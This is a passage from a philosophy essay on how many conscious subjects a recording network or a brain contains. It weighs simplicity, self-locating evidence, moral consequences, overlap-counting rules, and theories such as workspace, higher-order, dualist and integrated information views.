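Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra accept that dependent things sometimes don't make a theory worse. Each independent fundamental thing that a theory assumes is another way for it to be wrong, so a theory with fewer of them can be more probable than its rival, even if it implies more dependent things. But when two theories have the same fundamental things, neither has this advantage. Suppose that a third physicist, Dave, adds 200 particles to Feng's theory, all made of the same strings, although Feng's theory already explains every observation. The observations don't support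 Dave's particles, which makes it more likely that nothing does. His theory is worse for including them, even though they depend on the strings.

The situation in the network is similar. Everything the two million people do follows from who records whom, so their behaviour doesn't support a count of a million subjects over a count of two, or a count of two over none. If behaviour were the only evidence, the argument would remove ordinary subjects as well as the extra ones.

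We have other reasons to believe in ordinary subjects, including our own experience. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra accept that a claim can be rationally acceptable without support from observation if it follows from compelling premises. So the million subjects could be acceptable if ordinary cases strongly supported the fame view and the mutual-group rule. But Dave's particles don't follow from anything in Feng's theory, since Dave added them himself.

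Schaffer also considers counting dependent things against a theory, but giving them less weight than fundamental things. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra ask how anyone would set that weight. In the case of the network, a million subjects would together count as much as one extra particle if each had a millionth of the weight of a fundamental thing, but as much as 10,000 extra particles if each had a hundredth.

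### The evidence of being one subject and not another

Simplicity is at best a weak reason to prefer the smaller count. Builes and Hare, in *Why Aren’t I Part of a Whale?*, consider evidence of a different sort. Each of us knows which subject we are, and they ask whether this can count for or against theories that imply enormous numbers of subjects. They begin with three views:

- For every collection of material things, there is a material thing that they make up.
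- People are material things made of finitely many smallest parts.
- Whether a material thing is conscious depends only on what it is actually like in itself, and not on its surroundings or on what it would do in other circumstances.

Builes and Hare call the combination of these views the Lopsided Conscious Plenitude. It implies that there are a great many conscious beings. Everything in Barack Obama's body except one particular skin cell also makes up a material thing. If that cell had never existed, this thing would have been just like Obama, and conscious. The thing is the same in itself whether or not the cell is there, so it must be conscious now. The same reasoning applies to almost every other small part of him. It also works if only brains are conscious, because a brain without one of its quarks would presumably be conscious too.

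The number of these beings varies enormously from person to person. A body with n smallest parts contains 2^n − 1 different things, counting the whole body, so adding a single part roughly doubles the number. Builes and Hare call the heavier of the two of them Heavy and the other Light. Heavy weighs about 20 kilograms more and, at about 10^26 atoms per kilogram of flesh, has about 2 × 10^27 more atoms. Heavy therefore contains at least 2^(2 × 10^27) times as many things as Light. Most of these things may not be conscious, but Builes and Hare think it safe to assume that the ratio of conscious beings in Heavy to those in Light is also enormous.

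They introduce the next step with a story about prisons. Suppose you wake up in a prison and know that it is either the West Prison or the East Prison. You are equally confident in two hypotheses. On the lopsided hypothesis, the West Prison has 99 times as many prisoners as the East Prison. On the even hypothesis, both have the same number.

Builes and Hare use two principles to work out what you should believe. According to the De Se Distribution Principle, if you know that you are a prisoner and that 99% of prisoners are in the West Prison, and you have no other evidence about where you are, you should be 99% confident that you are there. According to Conditionalization, when you learn something new, your confidence in a hypothesis should equal your earlier confidence in it given that information. Before you learn where you are, you should therefore divide your confidence as follows.

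| Hypothesis | You are in the West Prison | You are in the East Prison |
|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 99/200 | 1/200 |
| Even | 50/200 | 50/200 |

If you then learn that you are in the West Prison, only the first column remains possible, so your confidence in the lopsided hypothesis should rise to 99/149, or about 66%. If you learn that you are in the East Prison, it should fall to 1/51, or about 2%.

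The same reasoning applies to Heavy and Light. Let P be the confidence that both should have in the Plenitude before considering which of them they are. Suppose that if the Plenitude is true, there are M conscious beings near Heavy for every one near Light. If it is false, each author should think they are equally likely to be near Heavy or near Light.

| Hypothesis | You are near Heavy | You are near Light |
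|---|---|---|
| Plenitude true | PM/(M + 1) | P/(M + 1) |
| Plenitude false | (1 − P)/2 | (1 − P)/2 |

When Heavy learns "I am near Heavy", Heavy's confidence in the Plenitude should become 2PM/(PM + M + 1 − P), and Light's should become 2P/(P + M + 1 − PM). With P at one half and M at 99, these formulas give the two results from the prisons. With the enormous M that the Plenitude implies, Heavy's confidence rises to about two thirds and Light's falls almost to zero.

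But Heavy is not the heaviest person alive. Suppose that the heaviest, whom Builes and Hare call Mr. G, weighs one gram more than anyone else. He contains at least 2^(10^23) times as many things as the next heaviest person, so nearly all the conscious beings that are parts of humans are parts of him. Anyone who is not part of Mr. G therefore has overwhelming evidence against the Plenitude. Mr. G has the same kind of evidence, because he is not part of the heaviest conscious animal, presumably a whale, and only that whale would have reason to be confident that the Plenitude is true.

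Neither author accepts this conclusion, but they resist it in different ways. Light rejects Conditionalization for information only about who or where one is. On this view, learning "I am near Light" should not change anyone's confidence in a general theory about what exists.

Heavy accepts Conditionalization here but rejects the De Se Distribution Principle. If the Plenitude is true, the vast number of conscious beings that are parts of Heavy are all directly aware of the same things, so it is a mistake to ask which single being has exactly this awareness. We can only ask which beings have it, and the answer is either the conscious parts of Heavy or those of Light. Heavy gives each answer a probability of one half, however many beings are in each set, so learning the answer doesn't change Heavy's confidence in the Plenitude. Builes and Hare admit that both replies are controversial.

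### Applying the argument to a chain

The fame view doesn't imply the Plenitude if we combine it with the mutual-group rule. That rule excludes any group inside a larger mutual group, so it implies that consciousness doesn't depend only on what a thing is like in itself. It also reduces the count for Within a Million from a number with hundreds of thousands of digits to a million, but that count is still lopsided enough for the argument to apply.

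Suppose the world contains only two systems, a chain wired like Within a Million and a pair of separate groups. On a profligate rule, the chain contains 1,000,000 subjects and the pair contains two. On a rival rule, each system contains two. You know you are a subject in one of these systems, and you are equally confident in the two rules. Builes and Hare's principles then divide your confidence as follows.

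| Rule | You are in the chain | You are in the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Profligate | 500,000/1,000,002 | 1/1,000,002 |
| Rival | 1/4 | 1/4 |

If you learn that you are in the pair, your confidence in the profligate rule should fall from one half to 4/1,000,006, or about four in a million. If you learn that you are in the chain, it should rise to about two thirds.

Light's reply would apply here unchanged. Heavy's reply would make the effect much smaller, because many groups in the chain have the same contents. If the chain has 21 different bundles, the most that the strict standard of fame allows, and the pair has two, then the profligate rule leaves 23 possible answers to which subjects have your awareness. The rival rule leaves four, if all its subjects have different contents. Learning that you are in the pair would reduce your confidence in the profligate rule to 4/27, or about 15%. With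 a looser standard of fame, there could be many more bundles, and the drop could again be severe.

The initial confidence of one half is also open to dispute. Some philosophers hold that your existence favours theories with more subjects, in proportion to their number. In this example, that would raise your initial confidence in the profligate rule from one half to 1,000,002/1,000,006. Learning that you are in the pair would then bring it back to exactly one half, so the argument would only cancel the rule's earlier advantage.

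Even if we accept Builes and Hare's principles and start with a probability of one half, the result depends on how many chains exist. Suppose, leaving other animals aside, that there are eight billion people and each contains one subject under either rule. You learn that you are one of these people and not part of a chain.

| Chains that exist | Confidence in the profligate rule after learning that you are a person |
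|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 49.997% |
| 8,000 | 33% |
| 8 million | 0.1% |

A single chain makes almost no difference, because even on the profligate rule it contains only a million subjects, far fewer than the eight billion people. With 8,000 chains, the profligate rule implies as many subjects in chains as there are people, and with 8 million chains it implies a thousand times as many. With no chains, both rules imply the same number of actual subjects, so being a person is equally likely on each. The argument is therefore evidence against profligacy, but it gives no reason to reject a theory merely because it would make subjects easy to create.

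If you don't know whether chains exist, learning that you are a person is evidence about that as well as about the rules. Suppose you think 8 million chains and no chains are equally likely, whichever rule is correct. Your confidence in the profligate rule then falls only from one half to about one third, while your confidence that there are no chains rises from one half to about two thirds.

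## Judging a count by its moral consequences

The number of subjects matters morally if each can suffer. Most people think it is better to cure two equally bad headaches than one, apparently because more subjects benefit. So if a network contains a million subjects, we may owe it far more than we owe one person. Some philosophers reject theories of the mind because they find such consequences absurd.

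The moral question therefore arises if the famous content is a pain, but not if it is only the neutral sound of a bell.

### Why larger people would come first

In 2017 the philosopher Jonathan Simon stated the common view about numbers as a principle he calls Hedonic Beneficence. It says that if we can relieve the pain of some experiencers, or relieve the pain of a larger number to the same degree, we ought to help the larger number, other things being equal.

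This is hard to deny in everyday cases, but it has strange results on a view like the one Builes and Hare discuss, which puts vastly more subjects in larger bodies. Cutter, in *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*, points out that larger people would then take priority. If Heavy and Light had equally bad headaches and we had one painkiller, we would have to give it to Heavy.

In Segal's medical version, if two patients need a kidney and are otherwise alike, the donor should choose the one with the greater surface area, because more conscious beings would survive. Someone deciding whether to donate at all would have to consider that millions of other conscious beings would share the discomfort and danger. Segal admits that a successful transplant would also save millions, but he doesn't think this makes the result more credible.

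The fame view avoids this result if we count mutual groups. A brain whose processes can all represent one another then contains one subject, whatever its size. But the view has other odd results. Suppose a drug can relieve either a pain that is famous throughout the Within a Million network or the equally bad pains of 999,999 unconnected people. If every mutual group is an experiencer, the network contains a million of them, and Hedonic Beneficence favours treating the network.

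The network's suffering would also be easy to remedy. If an engineer added enough links for every subject to record every other, the million subjects would become one, although the pain would be as intense and as famous as before. Anyone who adds up pain subject by subject has to say that this does about as much good as curing 999,999 people. That is harder to accept than the first result, because nothing in the network feels any better afterwards.

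### When every number grows by the same factor

A theory might seem harmless if it multiplied everyone's subjects equally. Suppose every person contains two subjects, a human animal and a brain. Helping two people instead of one then means helping four subjects instead of two, and helping the two people is still better.

Cutter replies that this works only for the simplest kinds of consequentialism, the view that we should do whatever has the best results. Many people think morality also includes prerogatives, which permit us to choose a worse result, and constraints, which forbid some ways of achieving the best one. Both usually stop applying when enough is at stake. You may refuse to undergo torture to save two strangers from it, but perhaps not to save a million.

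Suppose you may break a certain promise only if doing so would spare at least 100 subjects a severe headache, and it would spare 60 people. You should keep the promise. But if each person contains two subjects, breaking it would spare 120 subjects, so you may break it.

This example depends on a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is instead a ratio, so that you must accept torture only if it saves a million times as many subjects as are tortured. Then doubling the number of subjects in each person makes no difference, because twice as many are tortured too. Breaking the promise might also become twice as wrong if you had made it to two subjects. Cutter claims only that a new count can change our verdicts, and he is right about fixed thresholds. But people who discovered that everyone had always contained two subjects could reasonably double a threshold they had set while counting people.

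### Whether ethics is evidence about minds

A theory with strange moral consequences may still be true. Cutter illustrates the worry with someone who believes that we ought to recycle and infers that recycling must help the environment, since otherwise we would have no duty to do it. This inference is backwards, because we should find out whether recycling helps before deciding whether we ought to do it. Likewise, we should find out how many subjects a network contains and then adjust our ethics to fit.

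Cutter agrees about recycling but doesn't think the lesson holds everywhere. He thinks philosophy is largely a matter of making all our beliefs fit together, and that beliefs about what exists don't have absolute priority over beliefs about what we ought to do. His example is the view that only masses of atoms exist, and that none of them can survive losing a part. If that were true, you would not be the thing that made your promises last month. Cutter thinks we can reasonably reject this view partly because it fits badly with our beliefs about promises and responsibility.

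Roelofs disagrees about overlapping minds, and in *No Such Thing as Too Many Minds* examines metaphysical, phenomenological and moral arguments that they are more of a problem than overlapping physical objects. Roelofs concludes that all of them fail. A theory that implies many overlapping minds may be false, but Roelofs holds that we can't reject it for that reason alone.

According to Segal, Roelofs accepts Hedonic Beneficence only if we count nearly identical subjects as one. Everyday morality doesn't settle whether to count this way or strictly, because we ordinarily assume that both methods give the same number. Segal replies that he finds strict counting overwhelmingly plausible as soon as someone raises the question, and that he doesn't base his preference for it on everyday morality.

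Many people will not share that conviction about two beings who differ by one atom and feel the same pain. Even those who do have found only a conflict between three beliefs, any of which could be false: that each person contains many subjects, that we should help the greater number, and that larger people should not get priority. We probably hold the third largely because we assume that every person is one subject, whatever their size. If so, the third belief is poor evidence for that assumption, just as believing we should recycle is poor evidence that recycling works.

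Cutter's example of promises is more convincing because we would have to give up much of ethics if nobody lasted a month, whereas we could stop applying Hedonic Beneficence to overlapping subjects and keep nearly everything else. The moral case against the fame view is also weaker than the case against the theories Cutter discusses, because it concerns a network that nobody has built. We have firm beliefs about how to treat large and small people, but hardly any about how to treat a chain of two million processes.

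### Hidden subjects in the brain

The moral consequences of a large count are easier to examine in brains, since brains exist and people already make decisions that affect them. In their study for Rethink Priorities, Bob Fischer, Adam Shriver and Michael St. Jules consider the hypothesis that brains contain conscious subsystems whose experiences are inaccessible to the person who talks to us. The argument for it has two premises:

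1. Some neural subsystems would be conscious if they operated in isolation.
2. If a subsystem would be conscious in isolation, it is also conscious as part of a larger conscious system.

It follows that some subsystems are conscious. Carl Shulman, whose work the study discusses, supports the first premise by arguing that human brains contain many subsystems at least as complex as insect brains, and insects may be conscious. Block's China thought experiment supports the second premise. The citizens presumably stay conscious while they imitate a brain together, so being part of a conscious whole does not seem to prevent something from being conscious.

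The study examines the consequences for someone who wants to maximise expected welfare, which means weighting each possible outcome by its probability. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken's about 220 million. If there is one conscious subsystem for every 220 million neurons, a chicken's brain contains one and a human brain about 390, which the study rounds to 400.

Suppose that this person gives each premise a probability of only 0.2. The probability that both are true is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. In the remaining cases, the human brain contains a single subject. The expected number of subjects in a human brain is therefore

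0.04 × 400 + 0.96 × 1 = 16.96,

or about 17 times the number in a chicken. Someone who thinks the argument is 96% likely to fail would still have to give a human's pain about 17 times as much weight as a chicken's, if all the subsystems hurt when the whole brain does.

The numbers grow much larger if smaller subsystems can be conscious. Some adult insects have fewer than 10,000 neurons. If we divide brains into units of 10,000, a human has 8.6 million units and a chicken has 22,000. There are now three claims to assess, the two premises and the claim that units this small are conscious. At 0.2 for each, the probability of all three is 0.008, and the expected numbers are:

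- Human: 0.008 × 8,600,000 + 0.992 × 1 ≈ 68,801
- Chicken: 0.008 × 22,000 + 0.992 × 1 ≈ 177

Lower probabilities reduce these numbers, but the difference between humans and chickens shrinks more slowly than one might expect. The study also calculates the human figure for probabilities of 0.05. The rest of the table uses the same formula.

| Probability of each claim | Expected subjects, human | Expected subjects, chicken | Ratio |
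|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 68,801 | 177 | 389 |
| 0.05 | 1,076 | 3.7 | 287 |
| 0.01 | 9.6 | 1.02 | 9.4 |
| 0.005 | 2.1 | 1.003 | 2.1 |

A human counts for only twice as much as a chicken once each claim has a probability of about half a percent. *Within a Million* raises the same difficulty. If there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that every mutual group is a subject, the expected number of subjects in the network is about 1,000.

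### Why the study advises against acting on the hypothesis

Rethink Priorities uses these probabilities only as illustrations and does not recommend acting on the hypothesis. The calculation also assumes that the subsystems have pleasant or unpleasant experiences, since otherwise a hedonist can ignore them, and that their welfare rises and falls with what the whole person or animal reports. These assumptions may be false. If we have no idea how our actions affect the subsystems, the possible benefits and harms cancel out.

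Even with these assumptions, the hypothesis would probably not justify spending money on people instead of chickens. Chickens would have conscious subsystems too, so humans would gain at most a factor of about 400 relative to chickens. If a chicken's welfare counts as much as a human's, estimates cited in the study put corporate campaigns for chickens at 5,000 to 45,000 times as cost-effective as the best global health charities. The study does not endorse all these estimates, but even if the lowest is ten times too high, the chicken campaigns would still be more cost-effective. Anyone who sets the standard for consciousness low enough to include small groups of neurons should also take insects more seriously, including the roughly 20 quadrillion ants alive at any moment.

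The study also gives reasons to think the hypothesis is unlikely. Much research on consciousness looks for brain activity that accompanies people's reports of experience. Finding such activity in a group of neurons that reports nothing doesn't show that the group is conscious, because the evidence linking the activity to experience came only from whole people who could report. A theory that explains what consciousness is might apply to the group, but any such theory is much more controversial.

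Under functionalism, the number of neurons in a human brain doesn't by itself support the hypothesis either, because what matters is how the neurons are organised. A fruit fly's brain evolved to keep a fly alive, whereas an equally large part of a human brain evolved to help run a human being. Extra neurons are more likely to sharpen perception or combine more inputs than to repeat the functions needed for consciousness thousands of times.

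Finally, the study argues that nobody's probabilities here deserve much trust. No available experiment could settle the question, and someone could just as easily invent a theory on which small brains matter more because they have fewer ways to dampen intense feelings. The study therefore recommends more research and, in the meantime, perhaps treating different types of brain alike, or at least limiting how much money depends on the hypothesis.

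A defender of the fame view can use only some of these replies. Dennett meant fame to explain what consciousness is, so he can't say that it merely accompanies consciousness in people. The point about function doesn't help with Within a Million either, because each group there is wired exactly like a planet that we already counted as a subject. The defender can still question the second premise. If we count mutual groups, that premise holds for the million groups on the line but fails when everyone can record everyone, because the original planets then stop being separate subjects. The warning about untrustworthy probabilities applies fully, because another counting rule gives one subject instead of a million.

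### What overlap does to the arithmetic

The calculations in the study assume that subsystems do not overlap. If a brain's neurons formed a line and any run of 220 million neighbours counted as a subsystem, a chicken's brain would still contain one, but a human brain would contain almost 86 billion. With the same probability of 0.04, the expected number of subjects in a human brain would rise from about 17 to about 3.4 billion. If runs of 10,000 neurons counted instead, overlap would increase the human and chicken numbers by nearly the same factor, so the ratio between them would stay near 390.

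Roelofs has objected that the study's assumption seems unmotivated. If something can be conscious while it is part of a larger conscious system, there is no obvious reason why it could not also share parts with another. The hemispheres are the most promising candidates for conscious subsystems, but a person who has lost one still has the midbrain and other structures along with the remaining hemisphere. An intact brain contains two such systems, one for each hemisphere, and they overlap at the midbrain. Roelofs expects that allowing overlap would make it very difficult to separate one subject from another, leaving their number indeterminate.

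St. Jules accepts the point about overlap and treats the choice of counting method as partly a moral question. We could divide our confidence among several methods, as we might among moral theories, and adopt rules against double counting. If two subsystems and their combination all qualify, for example, one rule would let us count any two of them but not all three. Another would have us group heavily overlapping subsystems into clusters and count one from each. A third would let each neuron help identify only one subsystem, though it could still contribute to others.

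The third rule keeps the number of subjects from exceeding the number of neurons, but it does not reduce Schwitzgebel's large count. Person 1 can identify the first group, person 2 the second, and so on, so all million groups still count. The rule does exclude most of the groups in the network of cut pairs, reducing the count there to two million. A stricter rule, under which counted groups may not share any members, leaves only one group in Within a Million, because two would need 2,000,002 people.

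St. Jules wants such rules partly because, without them, some typical humans might contain vastly more subjects than others, and helping whales or elephants might take priority over helping people. He finds this very counterintuitive, but admits that his intuitions largely depended on such huge differences not existing. This dependence seriously weakens the intuitions as evidence of how many subjects exist. It matters less if the rules only determine how much moral weight overlapping subjects should get.

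Reducing Suffering's *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* suggests, as a first approach to Block's China, counting every citizen and then adding the collective mind, perhaps with a different weight. On this approach, minds that lie wholly inside other minds might need no such discount, but the approach may not extend to neighbouring groups in the network. The citizens have private lives that are not part of the collective mind's experience, whereas the groups may have no contents of their own.

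### Counting pains instead of subjects

A simpler way to avoid double counting is to count pains, which would give Heavy and Light equal claims to the painkiller. Sutton suggests this for thinkers who share a pain. She was replying to the philosopher Dean Zimmerman, who worried that a utilitarian would have to count a pain twice if a person and their body both felt it.

In *Should the Number of Overlapping Experiencers Count?*, Javier-Castellanos (2023) argues that this reply fails in a related case. Manuel and Jimena have equally painful migraines, but Manuel will later split into two people. According to Lewis's account of splitting, two people already share Manuel's body, so giving him our only painkiller seems to help more people. But intuitively, we have no more reason to help him than to help Jimena. Saying that the two people share one pain gives the intuitive answer, but Javier-Castellanos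 rejects that claim and prefers a theory on which there is only one person before the split.

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins who may share experiences, show why counting experiences is not always enough. In 2011 the journalist Susan Dominus reported that Krista likes ketchup but Tatiana does not, and that Tatiana once tried to scrape it off her own tongue when only Krista was eating it. If the twins shared a single taste, it was part of a pleasant experience for one and an unpleasant experience for the other, so we can't judge how good or bad it was without considering both. If they shared a severe pain, most people would also want to consider how it affected each twin.

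Cutter objects that counting only pains treats subjects as containers of value, which matter only because of the good or bad experiences in them. He suggests that if A is already in severe pain, it would be worse to make B feel that very same pain too.

Cutter also doubts that there would be fewer pains than subjects. On one view of experiences, there can't be fewer because, as Francescotti argued, each subject's being in pain is a separate condition. If a pain is instead an event in the brain, there is also a slightly smaller event that leaves out the movement of one particle. Cutter thinks that a physicalist who calls the first event a pain will find it hard to deny that the second is one too.

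The fame view can answer this in Schwitzgebel's model, where the processes are separate and easy to count. If a pain is a process that has become famous, one famous process is one pain, however many groups it reaches. The answer is less secure if a pain is the process together with its influence, because the process together with its influence on all but one member of its audience would probably also be a pain. In a real brain, processes may have no sharp boundaries, so even counting famous processes could fail.

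### One pain shared by a million subjects

Suppose person 1,000,000's state in Within a Million is a pain, everyone else records it, and nothing else is famous. The pain is then famous in all million groups. The table shows how many times the pain would count under each method, including the clusters and the overlap-weighted count from earlier.

| What we count | Number of times the pain counts |
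|---|---|
| Every mutual group | 1,000,000 |
| Groups that each have one process to identify them | 1,000,000 |
| Clusters of groups that share at least 99% of their members | 199 |
| Clusters of groups that share at least 90% of their members | 19 |
| Groups weighted by overlap | 1.83 |
| Groups that share no members | 1 |
| Pains | 1 |
| Largest bundles of contents that are actually famous | 1 |

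Cutter's question has most force if we picture B as someone who was comfortable until we added the pain. Groups at opposite ends of the line are a little like that, because they could have quite different experiences. The question has much less force for neighbouring groups, which have nearly the same members and, here, exactly the same contents. Adding another person to the line creates another group that feels the pain, but it is hard to believe that this makes the situation as much worse as a whole additional sufferer would.

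Some philosophers think much of a pain's badness depends on its effects on the rest of a mind. It can spoil a meal, interrupt a thought or cause fear. One sensation could therefore be almost twice as bad if two people with largely separate lives shared it. In the network, only the pain is famous, so it has no separate experiences to spoil. If the taste of the cookie and the sight of the airplane were famous at opposite ends of the line, the pain could spoil both, and we might reasonably count it almost twice.

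On the strict standard of fame, this reasoning cannot give a number near a million, because the network has at most 11 largest bundles. Giving the network priority over 999,999 people therefore requires the further moral principle that every group deserves full weight even if its experience is no different from its neighbour's. A looser standard of fame removes the limit of 11. If hundreds of thousands of groups then had importantly different experiences, counting pains by their effects on each bundle could restore much of the large number.

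## Comparing how other theories limit the number

The fame view's large count of subjects is no reason to prefer another theory that also gives a large count. Several other theories do, unless someone adds a rule to limit the number. The rules that philosophers and scientists have proposed all have drawbacks, and one would increase the count in the Within a Million case.

### Workspaces and monitors

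A workspace theorist can get one subject per animal by requiring that a content reach the whole system to be conscious. But if broadcasting is what makes a content conscious, it isn't obvious why broadcasting it to only part of the system wouldn't be enough. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel imagines a robot that broadcasts information about movement to one area and information about speech to another, with few connections between the two areas. He also considers someone on a park bench who sees trees, feels damp and remembers the past. With local broadcasting, the dampness could be experienced together with the trees and together with the memories, even if the trees and the memories were not experienced together.

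The theorist might compromise by requiring a content to reach at least a fixed share of the system, such as 85%. In Within a Million, only persons 700,000 to 1,300,001 have an audience that large. The taste of the cookie, which is the state of person 400,000, can reach only 70% of the system and so can't be conscious. Suppose we extend the line to three million people. Person 1,000,000, whose state is the sound of the bell, still has the same audience of two million, but that is now only two thirds of the system. Nobody else on the longer line can reach a noticeably larger share, so none of its contents can be conscious. Adding people who have no contact with person 1,000,000 would therefore end the experience of the bell.

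Requiring a fixed number of recipients instead of a share avoids this result. But then different contents can reach that number in different parts of the line, so the problem of counting subjects returns.

Higher-order theories face the same problem if several higher-order systems, or monitors, track overlapping sets of states. To copy Within a Million, we could build a million monitors that each track a million neighbouring states, with each monitor's set starting one place further along than the last. If every monitor gives rise to a subject, each extra subject requires one more monitor. Subjects are then easy to add only if monitors are simple, and a monitor that can represent a million states may not be.

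According to the philosopher David Rosenthal, a higher-order thought has content such as "I am seeing red", which seems to presuppose a single thinker. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that in an unusual system the thought might be indeterminate between "I" and "we", or might not be true. Either way, "I" doesn't limit the number of monitors that could produce such thoughts.

### Three boundary problems

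Fekete, van Leeuwen and Edelman (2016), in *System, Subsystem, Hive*, argue that every computational theory of consciousness has trouble with boundaries. A theory of this kind explains experience by the structure of a system's activity, so it should provide a measure of how conscious any system is. Anaesthetists already use a crude measure, a machine that turns electrical activity from the brain into a score between 0 and 100. Its makers fitted it to data, whereas a measure based on a theory should also apply to animals, computers and parts of brains. Three problems then arise, each of which has a counterpart in Schwitzgebel's network:

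- **Subsystems.** If a system scores well, many of its parts probably will too. When we link everyone to everyone, the first million people can still do everything they could do on their own planet.
- **Added parts.** A conscious system plus something irrelevant may also score well. A mutual group plus one person whom nobody can record is an example.
- **Hives.** Several conscious systems may score well when we treat them as one. Two sealed planets together contain all the famous contents that they contain separately.

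Fekete and colleagues consider giving up the search for a measure or accepting a "bizarre proliferation of minds", but they prefer to look for a further constraint on what counts as a system.

The mutual-group rule solves the problems of parts, additions and hives in the network. It doesn't count a group inside a larger mutual group, it leaves out the person whom nobody can record, and it never combines two planets. But it still gives a million subjects for Within a Million, because the groups there overlap without any of them containing another. So a theory can solve all three problems and still allow a huge number of subjects.

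### Cutter's argument against physicalism

Cutter thinks the trouble extends to physicalism in general, the view that facts about experience are nothing over and above physical facts. One version of his argument has three premises:

1. Uniqueness: There is exactly one conscious being in your vicinity, namely you.
2. Distinctness: You are not your brain.
3. Conscious Part: If physicalism is true, your brain is conscious.

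If all three are true, physicalism is false. "Vicinity" here means something like your chair, so the people in the next room don't matter.

To support the third premise, Cutter imagines Brainy, a brain in a vat that is an exact physical duplicate of your brain and gets the right stimulation from a computer. If physicalism is true, something in the vat is presumably conscious, and Brainy is the obvious candidate. Cutter also assumes that if one of two exact duplicates is conscious, the other is too, so your brain is conscious if Brainy is.

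A physicalist could reply that you are your brain, which makes the second premise false. Cutter then applies the argument to your brain minus one neuron. You are certainly not that object, but a duplicate of it in a vat could apparently be conscious. The same reasoning applies whichever neuron we leave out, so there would be billions of conscious beings in your chair.

Cutter defends Uniqueness partly by its moral consequences and partly as common sense. Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, argues that common sense is unreliable here. You find no second subject when you look inward, but each of several overlapping subjects would also find none and report "Nobody here but me!" Failing to notice other subjects is evidence against them only if we could expect to notice them if they existed.

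Cutter's argument is also about things that have experiences, whereas Schwitzgebel and Nelson define a subject as a bundle of experiences. If your brain and your brain minus a neuron share one set of experiences, there are two conscious things but only one bundle. So the argument doesn't show that physicalism multiplies subjects, defined as bundles, unless the experiences multiply too, which Cutter believes but Sutton denies.

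In another reply, the philosopher Ted Sider suggests that a thing is conscious if it has the right internal features and isn't a large part of something else that has them. He compares this to being a house. A house without one of its windows could still be a house, but while the window is in place, the rest of the building isn't a second house.

Cutter calls this reply a "wretched subterfuge", a phrase from Kant. Suppose a part of you is, in itself, exactly like someone in agony. Perhaps we shouldn't call that part conscious, since it belongs to something larger, but it is hard to see how that makes its condition any better.

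His objection also applies to the mutual-group rule, which stops counting the first planet as a subject as soon as we link it fully to the second. A fame theorist has a slightly better answer than Sider, because fame always depends on an audience. A pain that everyone on the first planet records is known to only half of the larger group, and that could matter if being conscious is nothing more than being widely known. But the million people who recorded the pain still have their records, so this answer won't satisfy someone who shares Cutter's intuition.

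### Whether dualists can do better

Cutter concludes that we should take dualism more seriously. Dualists believe that experiences are something over and above the physical facts and that laws of nature connect the two. Cutter claims that dualists can suppose these laws produce only one subject in each person.

On one form of dualism, the subject is an immaterial thing. The states of your body and your brain might each be enough to make it conscious, but both would act on the same subject. On another form, experiences belong to a physical thing, such as a human animal. The laws might then give experiences only to the largest thing with the right physical features, so that the animal is conscious and its brain is not. Many bodies that differ by only a few atoms may still be equally good candidates for being the animal, so Cutter suggests a law that picks one at random.

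The difference from Sider's view is substantive, because on his view a part of you remains in a state just like agony, whereas on this kind of dualism the part feels nothing. But the dualist still puts the number of subjects into the theory. Cutter admits that a dualist could just as easily describe laws that produce too many subjects. He thinks we can reasonably suppose that our laws don't, provided they are not much more complicated than the alternatives, because we already have good reason to believe in one subject per person. That may be fair for people, but we have no such prior knowledge of how many subjects a strange network contains.

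Suppose the law assigns one immaterial subject to each cloud of overlapping candidates. Any two groups in Within a Million overlap, even if they share only two people, so the whole line gets one subject. That subject would presumably experience the cookie and the airplane together, although nothing in the wiring connects them. If the line has three million people, the first and last groups share nobody, but a chain of overlapping groups still links them. It is then unclear whether a chain counts as one cloud, which is the same difficulty the chain rule raised.

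Random selection works better for the original line, because exactly one of its million groups would be conscious. On a longer line, however, the number of subjects would also depend on chance. Suppose the law picks a group at random, excludes every group that overlaps it, and repeats this until no groups are left. The mathematician Alfréd Rényi studied the same process as a puzzle about cars parking at random along a kerb until no gap is long enough for another. The cars fill about 75% of a long kerb on average, so a line of 100 million people would contain an average of about 75 subjects. A line of four million could contain two or three. Two lines with the same wiring and behaviour might therefore contain different numbers of subjects, and no experiment on the people could reveal which groups the law had picked.

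Cutter concedes that one physicalist view, the "organic" view, probably avoids the whole problem. It holds that only living organisms have parts, so brains don't exist as separate things and can't be conscious subjects in addition to the animal. He finds the view arbitrary and contrary to common sense. It also seems to imply that the network has no conscious subject, unless the processes together make up an organism.

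Roelofs doesn't look for a limit. In *Composite Subjectivity and Functional Structure*, Roelofs imagines a human body controlled jointly by one brain in its head and another in its foot. The two brains and the whole would be three subjects, and the whole would have both brains' experiences. Roelofs also thinks that the people in Block's China would stay conscious even though the nation they make up is conscious too. Applied to Schwitzgebel's line, this approach could allow subjects of many sizes. But Roelofs admits to having no developed theory of what unifies experiences, so we can't use this approach to determine which sets of people on the line would be subjects.

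### Keeping only the highest value

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, uses a calculation to limit the number of subjects. For a set of elements, such as neurons, we first calculate how much we can infer from their present state about what the set was doing just before and what it will do next. We then divide the set where a division makes the least difference and calculate again. The amount lost through the division is roughly the set's integrated information, written Φ (phi).

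Many overlapping sets in a brain will have some integrated information, so the theory includes an exclusion rule. Blackmon quotes the 2014 version: "Of all overlapping sets of elements, only one set can be conscious". The conscious set is the one with the highest value. The current version, from 2023, keeps this rule but uses a revised quantity called system integrated information. Its procedure is to find the set with the highest value, remove that set's elements, and repeat the search among the rest.

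In this example, which uses made-up values, eight elements contain three candidates, A, B and C, and no other set has any integrated information. A and C share no elements, but B overlaps both.

| Candidate | Elements | Value before | Value after a small change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 3–6 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| C | 5–8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Before the change, B has the highest value and excludes A and C, so there is one subject. After B's value drops by 0.2, A has the highest value and excludes B. C doesn't overlap A, so it counts as well, and there are now two subjects.

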